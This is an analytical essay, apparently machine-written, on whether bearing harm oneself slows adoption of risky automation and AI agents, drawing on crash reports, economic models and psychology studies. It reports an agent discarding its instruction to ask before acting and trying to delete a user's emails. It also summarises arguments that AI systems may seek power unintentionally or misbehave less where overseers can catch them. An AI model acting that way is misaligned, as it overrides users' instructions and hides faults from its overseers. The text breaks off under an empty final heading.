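# Does personal exposure to harm slow the adoption of risky automation?

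## What is being claimed, and what would test it?

Automation hands part of a task from a person to a machine. When the machine fails, the harm sometimes falls on whoever switched it on and sometimes on people who had no say. Forecasts of how fast risky artificial intelligence will spread often assume that people who would be hurt themselves will wait, test and monitor it, so it will spread slowly even where no law restricts it. This assumption matters a great deal for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. But the assumption is about how people behave, and people have long chosen automation that could hurt them, in cars, cockpits, trading accounts and hospitals.

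On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation system, switched on. The car moved left out of its lane, entered the paved wedge beside an exit ramp and hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph, according to *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Huang died in hospital. He had told his wife that the car had veered towards the same barrier before, according to KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Had Previously Complained About Autopilot*. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) reports that data from the car showed him correcting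 the steering there on earlier trips. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and ABC7 News reported that he had a game open on his phone.

One death can't settle how drivers behave in general, especially since investigators write up crashes but not the owners who noticed the same drift and switched the feature off for good. Still, knowing about a danger to yourself is evidently not always enough to make you avoid it. Huang knew more about this particular hazard than almost any buyer could, and he kept using the system on that stretch of road with his own life at stake.

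The assumption that personal exposure to harm slows adoption has a weak form and a strong form, which are easy to confuse. In the weak form, exposed adopters move more slowly than unexposed ones, other things being equal. The strong form is that exposure alone keeps unregulated adoption slow enough for people to find the risks and fix them.

The weak form could be true without helping much. If people who could get hurt wait an extra two months to adopt, but the fault takes two years to surface, exposure has slowed adoption and protected almost nobody. The strong form requires adoption to be slow relative to the discovery and repair of faults, and it requires the people at risk to be able to slow adoption. A forecaster who expects gradual deployment without regulation because nobody wants to hurt themselves is relying on the strong form, though most of the idea's everyday plausibility comes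 from the weak one.

### The terms

Exposure is the harm a decision-maker would personally suffer if the automation failed. External harm is the harm that would fall on people who did not make the choice. Exposure share is the fraction of the total expected harm that falls on the person or firm choosing to adopt. If *h* is the adopter's expected harm and *x* is the expected external harm, the exposure share is *h* / (*h* + *x*).

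A decision-maker's exposure and their share of the total exposure can differ greatly. Suppose a pilot decides how much flying to leave to the autopilot, and a crash would kill everyone on board. Flying alone, the pilot has an exposure share of 1. With 199 passengers, and counting each death equally, the share is 1/200. The pilot's own exposure is the same in both cases, and their fear for their own life also protects the passengers, because a crash would kill them all. Now suppose a firm runs an AI agent whose failure would cost the firm $1 million and its customers $9 million. The firm's share is 0.1, much higher than the pilot's 1/200, but a firm that can easily absorb a $1 million loss has little reason to be careful about its customers' $9 million.

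*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes adoption from diffusion, which people often confuse. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time.

Neither term captures delegation, which is how much a user lets the automation do without checking each action. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one, as Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). In the real inbox, the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails,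 which ended when Yue terminated the agent on the computer running it. Yue adopted early, delegated almost nothing that mattered for weeks, and then delegated a lot. A count of OpenClaw users would not show this change. Surveys of firms have the same limitation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put AI use at 88% of surveyed organisations in 2025, while describing the use of agents as still early.

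### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because they think safety concerns already greatly slow its adoption in highly consequential tasks. Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who will reoffend, who will file an insurance claim, or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the listed uses involves transformers, the design behind today's language models.

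They add two cases. Epic, a company that supplies software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses that physicians had already made. The other case is self-driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they practice on roads with people on them, and the process has taken over two decades.

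This is decent evidence that AI spreads slowly in dangerous places, but weak evidence that exposure is the reason. The institutions on that list of 50 mostly had small exposure shares and moved slowly anyway, so something other than fear for themselves was probably holding them back. When a court relies on a bad risk score, for example, the defendant is the one who goes to prison.

The sepsis tool is an even odder example. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite it to explain why complex models are hard to test. But hospitals chose the tool, patients bore most of the risk, and physicians were already getting its alerts when its failure was discovered.

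For most of those two decades, cautious customers had no self-driving cars to refuse. The developers were the cautious ones, and some of their caution surely came from exposure. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its poor safety was a factor. They also think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Licensing is a form of regulation, meaning binding state rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation often enforces the speed limits they describe. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act.

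Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also makes it hard to separate personal exposure from institutional rules. A survey by the American Medical Association found that about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two authors doubt that doctors will hand their decisions to ChatGPT, and they cite malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as guardrails. Liability does expose the doctor to a loss, but only because the law attached a penalty to the patient's injury. Without these institutions, most of the doctor's exposure would disappear, which is a problem for anyone who argues that exposure would slow adoption in a world without rules.

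Later in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on market forces, which they predict will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. In a comment quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, one of them expects strong business incentives against out-of-control AI to continue. This is an argument from exposure to harm in which the firm is the one exposed.

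They are confident that risk will act as a natural check on ceding control, but their historical examples suggest otherwise. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each industry, they argue, companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and the race ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. On this account, exposure to the costs improves safety when someone makes sure the firm bears them. They also warn that if a human must approve every action an AI takes, the human tends to approve them without scrutiny, or a less safe competitor wins. This warning is also hard to reconcile with their confidence in risk as a check.

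None of this amounts to the strong form, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't assert it. They want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave. The writer Derek Thompson's 2026 summary of their reading of history includes an early period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, which is roughly what the strong form says won't happen. Their argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) applies slow diffusion to the labour market but bases its case about misuse on other grounds, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

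The closest they come is a remark from April 2025 that nobody had yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation. The facts have changed since then. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, points out that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90% of its own code. Whether writing software counts as a consequential task is debatable, since software runs both hobby websites and banks. The critique's other point, that slow adoption by institutions may tell us little about how fast individuals will adopt AI, seems right as far as it goes.

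### Why people might deploy something that could hurt them

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the intuition behind the strong form. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we'd expect people not to fly, rather than constant crashes. Firms also have reason to be careful. By his figures, the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who made a doomsday virus would have a strong reason not to release it, because it would threaten them too. Carlsmith asks why, given such incentives, anyone would deploy an AI agent that would seek power in ways nobody intended.

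Carlsmith splits the decision into what people believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. The reasons he lists for deploying it are profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, the thrill of discovery, keeping up with a competitor and getting there before someone worse does. The reasons against are an unreliable product, legal and reputational costs, concern for strangers, and harm to the decision-makers and their families. That personal exposure counts only in proportion to how likely the decision-makers think failure is, and failure looks unlikely when a system has behaved well in every test. Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and look fine, since he doesn't expect people to deploy obviously broken ones. Yue's weeks of good results in a test inbox are a small example of how confidence in a system builds.

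Accurate beliefs wouldn't fully solve the problem. One person's decision to deploy may add very little to a shared danger, but many such decisions can add up. If each of 1,000 deployments independently carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is overconfident or doesn't mind risk. Some people also knowingly accept a risk of death. Carlsmith mentions personal power, glory, military victory, a cause, and scientific discovery as reasons, and he doesn't think that knowing an action could kill them is much evidence that someone won't take it.

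He also doubts the second half of the strong form, where people find the risks and fix them, because people can see a problem without solving it. Developers may train away the behaviour they can see and leave its cause in place. More capable systems may misbehave less often where anyone can catch them, so the warnings could stop while the danger remains. Some actors will continue anyway, because they think the risk is lower or want the benefits more than others do.

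Carlsmith describes ways that exposure could fail, and acknowledges that he has no data on how often it does. He notes that pharmaceutical companies compete fiercely to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and legal liability keep minimum standards high. Which of these forces matters most in a given industry is an empirical question.

### What a fair comparison has to rule out

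The ideal experiment would offer the same product, at the same price and under the same law, to two groups that differed only in who bore the harm when it failed, and measure how quickly each group adopted it. The historical record contains only industries in which several things change together.

Regulation is the most serious confounder, because states tend to regulate hardest where failure kills, and exposure can be high in those areas too. Price also slows adoption, whether or not people are afraid. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of US adults had taken up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, against 20% for personal computers within three years, but a computer was an expensive purchase and a chatbot can be free. The effect of immature technology is harder to separate out, since an unreliable machine is both less useful and more dangerous.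 If nobody buys a house-cleaning robot that might kill the cat, an example from Carlsmith, they may be worried about the cat or just think it's a bad robot. Limited access can also hold adoption back. Spotify, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out, was invitation-only at first, so its early growth is poor evidence of how many people wanted it.

All of these can make adopters look more cautious than they are. Early adopters create the opposite error, making people look less cautious than they are. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, had only about 200 million a year later. The first people to adopt a product tend to be those who fear it least or gain the most from it, so their speed is a poor guide to everyone else's. They may also be unusually skilled, in which case their accident record makes the product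 look safer than it would be for other users.

Exposure can also come with the benefit. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life, which is also when it can do its user the most damage. Someone who grants that access may be careless, or may have weighed the risk and decided the agent was worth it. How long an exposed person should wait depends on how the benefit compares with the risk, and without some idea of that, we can't tell whether someone is being cautious or is indifferent to the risk.

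No single industry gets around all of this. Five of them together might, at least partly, because driver assistance, aviation, finance, medical devices and AI agents differ in their rules, their prices and their victims. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who chooses the automation, and who bears the harm? Without this there is no exposure share, and slow uptake by a hospital tells us nothing about how patients would choose.
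2. How fast did use spread, once people could actually buy the product and afford it?
3. How much control did users hand over, and did they check less as time went on? A driver who buys the system on the first day and watches it like a hawk is more cautious than one who waits five years and then reads a book at the wheel.
4. What happened after accidents? The strong form needs bad news to change something: users pull back, or makers repair the fault, before many more people take up the product. If use carries on as before, people may have judged the risk worth taking, or the news may never have reached them, and the size of the risk helps to tell which. If use falls only after a regulator steps in, exposure doesn't get the credit.

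## When should someone who bears the harm wait?

Someone who cares only about their own gains and losses should adopt a risky technology when the gain exceeds their part of the expected harm. If *b* is the yearly gain, *p* the yearly chance of failure, *H* the total harm from a failure and *s* the adopter's exposure share, they should adopt when

*b* > *s* × *p* × *H*

Suppose an automated system saves its owner $2,000 a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so adopting the system is profitable on average only for an owner who bears less than 20% of the harm. An owner who bears 10% saves $2,000 a year at an expected cost of $1,000, while everyone else loses $9,000 a year on average. An owner who bears all of the harm should not adopt the system.

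The 20% cutoff depends on how much the system saves. If it saved $4,000 a year, the cutoff would be 40%, and if it saved more than $10,000, even an owner who bore all the harm should buy it.

The cutoff also depends on what the owner believes. An owner who thinks the chance of failure is 1 in 5,000 puts the expected harm at $2,000 and would break even while bearing all of it. Underestimating the danger fivefold has the same effect on the decision as shifting 80% of the harm to other people. The rule also assumes that people care only about average outcomes. It therefore probably understates how careful a sensible exposed person would be, since most households with $10 million would pay more than $10,000 a year to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it.

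### Waiting to learn

Most adopters can wait, but the rule treats the choice as now or never. Suppose a product is worth $2,000 a year to its user, who bears all of the harm. It is equally likely to be safe or to have a fault that costs the user $3,000 a year on average. The expected harm is $1,500 a year, so the rule favours buying. A buyer who can't reverse the decision has an expected gain of $5,000 over ten years.

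Now suppose that a year of other people's experience will show whether the fault exists. Someone who waits gives up a year of use and then buys only if the product is safe. They expect to gain $9,000, which is half of nine years' gains at $2,000 a year. The extra $4,000 is the option value of waiting, which is what an adopter gains by delaying until they know more about the risk.

A buyer who can stop at any time has no reason to wait. Someone who buys at once, and quits if the fault turns out to be real, expects $9,500, including the first year's average gain of $500, which someone who waits would miss. Waiting is valuable when people can't undo the decision or its consequences, such as a death.

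The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might have a disastrous flaw. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back. In simplified notation, a sector should switch before any disaster when

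*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*

The left side is the flow gain, the extra output per year from using the new technology (*N*) instead of the old one (*O*). On the right, *μ* is the currently believed probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. Their product is the chance of disaster in the coming year. *η* is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. *K* is the long-run loss from being stuck, which is the present value of the old technology's future output minus the present value of the new technology's future output after subtracting the damage. If *η* were zero, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better, because it could switch back when the disaster came.

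In the numerical example in the working-paper version of Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors would be stuck. Suppose a sector's old technology produces $100 a year and its new one $110, and the damage would cancel out everything the new one produces. With the paper's 2% growth rate and 4% discount rate, the old technology's future output is worth $5,000 today, which the sector would lose if it were stuck. The chance of a disaster that leaves it stuck is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5% a year. The expected loss is therefore $25 a year, against a gain of $10, so the sector should wait.

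How long to wait depends on how quickly belief in the danger falls. In the model, this belief, *μ*, falls while no disaster occurs, following d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*), where *λ* is the yearly disaster rate if the danger is real. If the belief starts at 50% and the rate is 0.5 a year, the chance of two years without a disaster is 37% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't. Two quiet years therefore lower the odds that the danger is real from 1:1 to 0.37:1, a probability of 27%. After four quiet years, the probability is 12%.

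The working paper's disaster rate is only 0.05 a year, so a quiet year is much weaker evidence of safety. The sector above should switch once the belief falls to 8%, which takes about 21 quiet years if nothing else changes. With a rate of 0.5, the same danger would be ten times as likely to strike in the first year, but the sector would need to wait only about seven years, because each quiet year would be stronger evidence of safety.

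Optimal adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much they stand to lose. Those with the least at risk switch first, and others follow as the believed risk falls and the new technology's advantage grows. In the working paper's example, where the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. Most sectors switch in the second half of that period. Under the formula, about 3% switch within 20 quiet years and 78% within 40.

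If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster is also more dangerous to be stuck with. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix* (2024), adoption is much faster, and faster growth speeds it up instead of slowing it down.

So far, this describes what a planner who counts all the damage would choose. A firm that keeps all of the output but bears only part of the damage has a smaller *K*, so it switches too early. In one illustration by Acemoglu and Lensman, the share of the damage that firms bear falls from 100% in the safest sectors to about 45% in the most dangerous. By their formula, these firms would have switched in 92% of sectors after 30 quiet years, when the optimal figure is 29%. Firms can also switch sectors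 in the wrong order, since they may have the least to lose in the sectors that threaten society most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for social media platforms.

Those partly exposed firms still take about 30 years to adopt fully, but anyone relying on exposure to slow adoption should note that this delay depends on the new technology's slow start. In this example, it begins no better than the old one and gains on it by just 0.6 percentage points a year, so for decades there is little to gain from adopting early. If it were twice as productive from the first day, with everything else the same, then by the formula 26% of sectors would switch immediately under full exposure, compared with 80% for the partly exposed firms.

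### When only use reveals the fault

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They do so mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls their version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only if people use the technology.

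His model has two periods. More use in the first makes it more likely that any harm comes to light before the second. Say the technology brings $1 of benefit per period, does $4 of harm per period if it's harmful, and has a 35% chance of being harmful. Using it in the first period loses 40 cents on average. But wide use also reveals whether it's harmful, and if people can stop, they'll continue only if it's safe. If the next period counts for 90% as much as this one, that's worth about 59 cents, so it makes sense to go ahead and expect a loss at first. With nothing to learn, adoption would pay only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Learning raises the cutoff to 39%. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints this cutoff with a minus sign where his own payoff formula implies a plus. The 39% follows from the payoff formula.)

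If people can't stop using the automation once they adopt it, whether to wait depends on the planner's initial beliefs. A planner who would have adopted anyway should slow down, while one who leaned against adopting may want to start small to learn about the risk. If the learning happens in a lab, it is never a reason to adopt sooner.

But Gans's planner gets the full value of what early use teaches. An individual who goes first takes the risk while everyone benefits from the lesson, so each person has a reason to wait for others. One person's experience also teaches very little about rare harms. Suppose there's an even chance that a product has a fault which hurts 1 user in 1,000 each year. Someone who uses it safely for three years should lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 50% to 49.9%. If 5,000 people use it for a year without an accident, the estimate should fall below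 1%. Summer Yue could have found a common problem during weeks of using OpenClaw in a test inbox, but almost certainly not one this rare.

This is a problem for the strong form of the assumption, which needs adoption to be slow relative to the discovery of faults. If use reveals the faults, slow adoption slows their discovery too. A hundred cautious users would need 50 years to collect the evidence that 5,000 users collect in one. If every year of use carries the same risk, slow adoption doesn't even reduce the number of people hurt before the first accident is noticed. It does reduce the number who take up the product between the first accident and the repair. That number can still be very large, particularly when a fault takes months to trace or the maker is slow to fix it.

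In practice, people learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a single model, where a side effect may become visible only after enough time, however many people use the technology. For example, a million users for a month can't reveal a fault that takes two years to develop. In the model, a firm can scale a technology up but not back down, and it either bears less of the harm than society does or gets more of the benefit. Going slowly has option value because the firm can still stop at a low level if bad news arrives later.

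Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology may scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap does society no harm on average, because a firm that underweights the danger and still holds back must have a good reason. But a firm's choice to go fast doesn't show that going fast is safe, and without the cap it would go at whatever speed suits it. The model doesn't estimate that speed.

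### Why someone fully exposed might still hurry

If the benefits are large enough, full exposure doesn't prevent fast adoption, even when the harm is death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and society should shut the AI down immediately. This is the threshold rule with an exposure share of 1.

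How long to keep going depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase, so at some point they should stop. Under log utility, a standard assumption in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a moderately more cautious utility function, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the risk run is 4%. The acceptable risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on the choice of utility function. Jones says that he made up the 1% and 2% figures, so none of these results is a forecast.

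Health benefits raise the acceptable risk more than extra consumption does. In a second model, Jones calculates how large a one-time extinction risk would be worth taking for fast growth. With the more cautious utility function, he gets 4.9%. If the AI would also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, he gets 29%. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

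Jones's calculations leave out the possibility that the risk falls while people wait, though he notes that this could justify a delay. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original results. In the corrected results, pausing is optimal in some cases where it wasn't before.

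*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the argument about health much further. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery, because the people deciding are already going to die. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which others have used. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would let them live about 1,400 more years on average. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

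The 97% cutoff is calculated correctly, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If the medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, the cutoff falls to about 44% even with the full 1,400 years. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so adding up years overstates how much risk they would take.

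According to his paper, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. With the same 3% discount rate, someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 87%, and someone with 60 years left only 34%. Both are fully exposed, because either would die if the launch went wrong, but the person with five years left would lose much less. The same reasoning applies to far more ordinary technology. The *p* in the threshold rule should be the risk with the automation minus the risk without it, and that difference can easily be negative for a patient whose condition is killing them.

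When Bostrom assumes that further safety work reduces the risk, waiting becomes worthwhile, but most of the optimal delays are under ten years. They are longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and almost no progress leaves little to gain by waiting. If the risk is extreme and there is no progress, however, the best choice in the model is never to launch. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can make it safer much faster once they have the system itself to study.

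The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote Bostrom's calculation as if it supported a policy, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy. It counts only the interests of people now alive, but they also care about their children and about what happens after they die, which would make many of them more cautious than their own life expectancy suggests.

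Still, a narrowly selfish decision-maker wouldn't count any of that, and the exposure argument relies on selfish caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Someone who might die in a disaster might also die of old age while waiting for the technology to become safe, which gives them a reason to hurry if they believe it could save them.

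### Exposure stops at what one has to lose

An exposure share can be smaller in practice than on paper, because people can't pay more than they have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses cases where someone causes more harm than they could compensate. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

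Suppose the earlier system, which saves its owner $2,000 a year and has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $10 million of harm, harms only other people, but the owner is legally liable for all of it. Their exposure share is 100% on paper, but an owner with $1 million can lose only that much. Their expected loss is therefore $1,000 a year, so they should buy the system. Liability would deter only owners with more than $2 million. The same limit makes people less careful after they adopt. A $500 precaution that halves the yearly chance of failure prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but it saves an owner with $500,000 only $250, so they skip it. In Shavell's model, people with few enough assets take no precautions at all.

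This is the result under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Because being careful removes their liability entirely, people with limited assets have a stronger reason to do it. But the rule doesn't stop them from adopting something too dangerous to be worth using, since a careful owner pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

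Insurance could in principle restore the missing exposure by making the owner pay for the whole risk through the premium. But people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Insurance can also make people less careful unless the insurer can see what precautions they take. An insurer can check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but it's much harder to check how well the staff behave. An insurer would have the same difficulty finding out how closely the user of an AI agent checks its work.

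The state can require people to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to take part in a dangerous activity, but may also exclude people with few assets who should be allowed to take part. Because these requirements are a form of regulation, a forecast that assumes no regulation can't rely on them.

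A driver with no savings has as much reason to fear a crash as a rich one. But a driver, like the pilot with 199 passengers, has only one life to lose, and a firm's loss is likewise limited to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. If the law holds the utility fully liable, its exposure share is 100% when the worst accident would cost $100 million and 2% when it would cost $5 billion. Making the $5 billion accident twice as bad would give the utility no further reason to be careful.

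## Are people more careful when the harm falls on themselves?

The threshold rule describes someone who counts only harm to themselves. Few people are that selfish, and across many tests psychologists have not found that people are, on average, more careful with their own safety than with a stranger's.

### Choosing for oneself and for somebody else

In the usual experiment, participants choose between a safe option and a risky one, either for themselves or for a friend, stranger or patient who bears the consequences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 such studies with 7,576 participants. The average difference in risk-taking between choices for oneself and choices for others was 0.009 standard deviations, or practically zero.

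That average combines opposite results. In choices about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, people took more risk for others than for themselves, by 0.55 standard deviations. Choices about money showed no overall difference. In medical choices, people took less risk for others, by 0.27 standard deviations, so the typical person choosing for themselves took more risk than about 61% of those choosing for someone else. Medicine is the closest of the three to dangerous automation, and its results show people being more careful when the harm would fall on someone else.

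Other meta-analyses differ on the overall average but find that people protect others from losses. Pavel Atanasov's, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covered 18 studies and found that people were slightly more cautious for others, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 when people could lose something and disappeared when they could only gain. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found a small average effect of 0.10 towards more risk for others. But Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports that their figures for high-stakes scenarios showed more caution for others, from −0.66 to −0.78.

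*Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves* (Ubel et al., 2011) surveyed American primary care physicians, giving each a scenario about either colon cancer or avian influenza. In both scenarios, one treatment offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant lasting effects. The study randomly assigned physicians either to imagine being the patient or to recommend a treatment to one. Among the 242 who answered the cancer scenario, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the treatment with the higher death rate, compared with 24.5% of those advising a patient. Among the 698 who answered the influenza scenario, 62.9% of those choosing for themselves picked it, compared with 48.5% of those advising a patient.

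Someone who would rather run a higher risk of death than live with a serious side effect may simply know what they want, so it would be a stretch to call these physicians reckless with their own lives. A physician advising a stranger doesn't know what the stranger wants, and survival is safer to recommend. It's also easier to defend in court. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors chose more conservatively for patients because they feared legal consequences. To the extent that this explains the gap, the doctors were cautious with patients in order to protect themselves from legal action.

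In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) asked students about everyday dangers. The students chose the risky option 30.5% of the time for themselves and 18.0% of the time for a friend, a difference that side effects don't explain. About half would stay in an aeroplane seat next to someone with flu, but only 16% would leave a friend there. Another group, asked to predict what a friend would do, expected the friend to take the risk 32.4% of the time, so the students didn't think their friends were more timid.

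Stone and colleagues think people choosing for someone else follow the socially approved rule, while people choosing for themselves weigh everything, including the inconvenience. Moving seats means waiting for everyone else to sit down, but someone who decides that a friend should move doesn't have to wait. People deciding for themselves bear both the harm and the effort of avoiding it. The same is true of automation, where the driver who would be hurt in a crash also has to keep watching the road.

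The students seemed to know that they fell short of their own standards. In an earlier test of 25 safety scenarios, they said they would actually take the risk 43.2% of the time, but ideally would take it only 29.8% of the time. People asked how cautiously they would use a dangerous product may therefore describe how they would ideally behave. Stone and colleagues chose the eight scenarios for the main experiment from those where students clearly approved of caution, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary life.

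Results also vary with who is choosing. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 7% of physicians would accept an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit for themselves, and 3% would recommend it. Among healthy members of the public, 10% would accept it and 21% would recommend it. Mayiwar ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders, who chose for themselves or for a client or colleague in scenarios about pensions, layoffs and pay. Choices for oneself and for others did not differ consistently. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations, so they are evidence against a large difference but could easily have missed a small one.

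Almost all of the medical and safety evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and most of the financial studies involve trivial sums. A larger problem with applying this evidence to automation is that the choosers in these experiments gain nothing by putting someone else at risk. A firm that deploys a dangerous product keeps the revenue while other people bear the harm, and someone who is careful on a friend's behalf may be much less careful when they profit from the risk.

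In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett et al., 2014), participants could earn money by accepting painful electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. Most demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. This is evidence against pure selfishness, but it may not apply to risky products, because the shocks were certain and had a single victim. Someone who deploys a product with a 1-in-1,000 chance of hurting an unknown customer next year may never think of a victim at all.

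Accountability can also change how people treat risks to others. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with someone else's money than with their own, until the experimenters held them accountable.

The averages could also hide opposite effects in cautious and bold people. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, people who were cautious for themselves took more risk for a stranger, while people who were bold for themselves took less. If the first people to adopt a risky technology are bolder than most, they may take more risk with themselves than they would with anyone else.

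People do avoid things they expect to hurt them, and none of this evidence refutes that. But the forecasts depend on the more specific assumption that people avoid danger to themselves more than danger to others. For physical harm, the experiments mostly suggest the opposite.

### Risks people choose

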